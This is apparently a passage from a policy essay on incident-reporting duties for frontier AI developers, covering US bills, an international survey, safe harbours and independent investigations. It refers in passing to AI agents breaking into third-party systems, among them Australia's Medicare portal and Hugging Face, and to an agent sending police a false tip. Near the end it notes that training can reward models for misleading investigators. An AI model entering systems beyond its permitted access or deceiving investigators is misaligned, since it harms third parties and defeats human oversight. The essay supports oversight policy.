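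The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act followed on 23 July. Its main sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, they took it from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act and introduced it within seven weeks of that draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Combining audits with incident reports makes sense because an auditor can look for incidents that a company left out.

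Congress had passed neither bill by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

Two other bills are easy to confuse with these. A Senate bill from Mark Warner would replace the government's voluntary arrangement for access to models with a compulsory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the summer's break-ins.

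### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models built abroad. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter to AI policy but host no frontier developer. It records both existing rules and missing ones. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions address at least three of the survey's four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting), but only five have more than one provision in every area.

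Most existing reporting duties come from older laws and apply to the organisations those laws already covered, such as supervised firms and online platforms. Developers often have no duty to report. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the survey were in binding law.

Schwab and colleagues also found gaps in the laws of California and the EU that an earlier comparison had identified. The laws don't require companies to report near misses, and they provide no way to add up related events that each fall below the reporting threshold. They also have no procedure for treating an event as more urgent when its harm would be irreversible.

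Australia is among the governments planning to fill these gaps, after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. Wider reporting duties in California or the European Union would not necessarily help Australia, because an authority in either place could receive a prompt report and never pass it on. An Australian rule would need to cover foreign companies whose agents enter Australian systems, require them to tell the affected agency directly, and provide a contact point staffed at all hours. The rule would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in Australia, but the largest developers all want customers there.

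### Too many reports, at the worst moment

A low threshold could bury the few important reports among thousands of trivial ones, as FMF fears, but officials don't need to study every minor event separately. Wei and Heim list uses for incident data that depend on many cases, such as judging whether a safeguard works or estimating risks for insurers. If ten developers summarised their minor incidents every quarter, an agency would receive 40 documents a year. Serious events would still need separate reports, and the agency would need the right to ask for the individual entries behind a summary, because a developer could hide a serious event in a total.

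Reporting can also take staff away from an emergency, because the engineers who understand an escaped agent are the ones who have to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a thorough report after the company has resolved the incident. They add that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may not need a fast report to the government. The full explanation can reasonably wait, but the victim needs to be told promptly. A company can assign someone outside the response team to send the victim a short notice, and five paragraphs were enough for Services Australia to find its flaw.

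### Lawsuits and the temptation not to look

A candid report carries the same legal risk as a candid log entry. Hoefer points out that such a report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies can't easily estimate the risk, because American law has not settled who is liable when an agent causes damage on its own. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over this question as the Trump administration relies on legal liability to enforce AI safety. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agent to break in.

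Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the report while letting them use the underlying records, much as American law does for hospitals' confidential safety reports. A general duty also removes a disadvantage that Arnold and Llerena observe in voluntary systems, where the companies that disclose the most attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

A more difficult problem is that a company can avoid a duty to report incidents by not finding any. Arnold and Llerena describe a law that requires a report only when a risk assessment reveals a problem, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. A company then benefits from doing a poor assessment or none at all. They propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that a company doesn't look more dangerous than others because it searched harder. GovAI's rule on preserving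 data would also help, because a company that chose not to look could expect an inspector or a journalist to find the evidence later.

None of this removes the incentive entirely. A developer will always know better than a regulator where its monitoring is weak, and minimum standards tend to lag behind new kinds of agent. The duty would work better if someone outside the developer randomly checked agents' transcripts.

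### Secrets and unread reports

Reports may contain details useful to attackers, such as an unfixed flaw, or to competitors, such as a training method. An agency that collects reports from every frontier developer would also be an attractive target for spies. It could reduce these risks by collecting only short summaries and requiring companies to keep the full transcripts and show them to inspectors on request.

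Complete secrecy would prevent outside experts from helping to analyse incidents. Arnold and Llerena describe how outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, analysed the Hugging Face breach in public within days and asked many of the important questions. An agency could wait to publish an account until the company had fixed the flaw, and leave out the technical steps that an attacker could copy.

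The hardest objection to answer seems to be that governments may be unable to use the reports they receive. Arnold and Llerena accept that sending a report to a state agency with little authority has most of the drawbacks of reporting and few of the benefits. They propose sharing reports with state leaders and, where national security is at stake, with the federal government, and bringing in outside auditors to help. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of their internal models, which may be the most relevant to national security. They also note that the EU can share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it, so American officials could learn from reports sent to Brussels.

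These answers depend on money and expertise that a reporting law alone doesn't provide. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the places they studied, almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their own findings. Still, a government has little reason to hire people to read incident reports if no company has to send any. It could begin with a narrow duty and expand it as its staff grows.

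### How a safe harbour could work

A safe harbour could limit how others may use a report or reduce the penalty for the incident itself. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system. It also suggests legal sanctions for companies that deliberately or negligently misreport.

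Whether a reduced penalty encourages reporting depends on how likely the incident is to be discovered anyway. In a hypothetical case, a developer's careless test lets agents into another company's server. The regulator would fine the developer $10 million if it found out, and it has a one in five chance of finding out without a report. The developer would therefore pay $2 million on average if it stayed silent and, without a reduction, the full $10 million if it reported.

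Halving the fine for companies that report isn't enough, because reporting would still cost $5 million, while staying silent costs $2 million on average. The regulator would have to reduce the fine by more than 80 per cent or add a separate penalty for concealment. With the fine halved, that penalty would have to exceed $15 million, since a one in five chance of paying $25 million also costs $5 million on average. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside a legal duty to report, which lets the regulator penalise companies that stay silent. Better detection also helps, because if the regulator had a 60 per cent chance of finding out, staying silent would cost $6 million on average and halving the fine would be enough.

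A safe harbour should not protect:

- a report that is late, knowingly false or missing important facts;
- deliberate or reckless lawbreaking;
- a repeat of a failure that the company knew about and had a fair chance to fix;
- a company that failed to warn the affected party;
- any company against a victim's claim for compensation.

The last exclusion will make some developers hesitate, but without it the victim would pay for the developer's honesty.

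Critics can object that even this version shields negligence. A company could run a badly designed test, let its agents break into someone's server, report it the same day and pay only half the fine. That would sometimes happen, and it is a real drawback, though the exclusion for known failures limits it. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, so a regulator could argue that the company had lost its protection by the time of the breach. But the exclusion also gives staff a reason not to write down what they notice, because a log entry proves that the company knew. To counter this, the regulator could allow a fixed period for repairs after an entry, and treat failing to record an obvious problem as worse than failing to fix it quickly.

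GovAI recommends a pilot, which seems right because nobody knows how AI companies would respond. A government could run one for two years and check randomly chosen transcripts to see whether companies were reporting a larger share of their incidents.

The White House has moved towards its own safe harbour, but accounts differ on whom it would protect. Eastland reported that the task force, after meeting on 12 November, had advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents. This was a sharp change from October's threats. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, describes protection for companies that are affected by AI-driven attacks and report in good faith. EconoTimes likewise mentions operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies.

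Under the second version, Hugging Face might have been protected for reporting the attack, but OpenAI would not have been. The task force may have discussed both versions. Either way, it was advising federal agencies, and its advice can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Twelve months is also short, because a lawsuit or investigation can easily last longer.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats with each other or the government. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The act could cover the technical traces of an AI agent's attack on a server, but it was not written for cases like an agent sending a false tip to the police.

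### Investigations that a company can't refuse

CSET and GovAI both want independent investigations of the most serious incidents. CSET would give the task to a permanent agency that looks for root causes and recommends safety measures. GovAI would include serious near misses. It argues that the voluntary inquiries of 2026 produced useful lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. EU law doesn't require an outside investigation, even when a company has reported an incident.

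The case for compelling companies to share information is that the company under investigation has the most reason to avoid certain questions. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the public needed to know whether OpenAI had secured its test environment properly, how long it took to notice the Hugging Face breach, and whether it should have anticipated the breach from similar incidents. OpenAI later answered some of these questions itself, but its agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their inquiry. An agency with legal powers could demand the records, interview the staff who let the run continue, and publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

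Such an agency would need written criteria for opening an investigation, so that neither the company nor a minister friendly to it could prevent one. It might investigate whenever an AI agent enters a third party's systems and the developer fails to notice within a day. Like the NTSB in aviation, it should have no power to fine anyone, though a regulator could bring its own case using other evidence.

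Qualified investigators would be hard to find because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's account of its actions with records the agent could not have changed, such as the logs of the server it entered.
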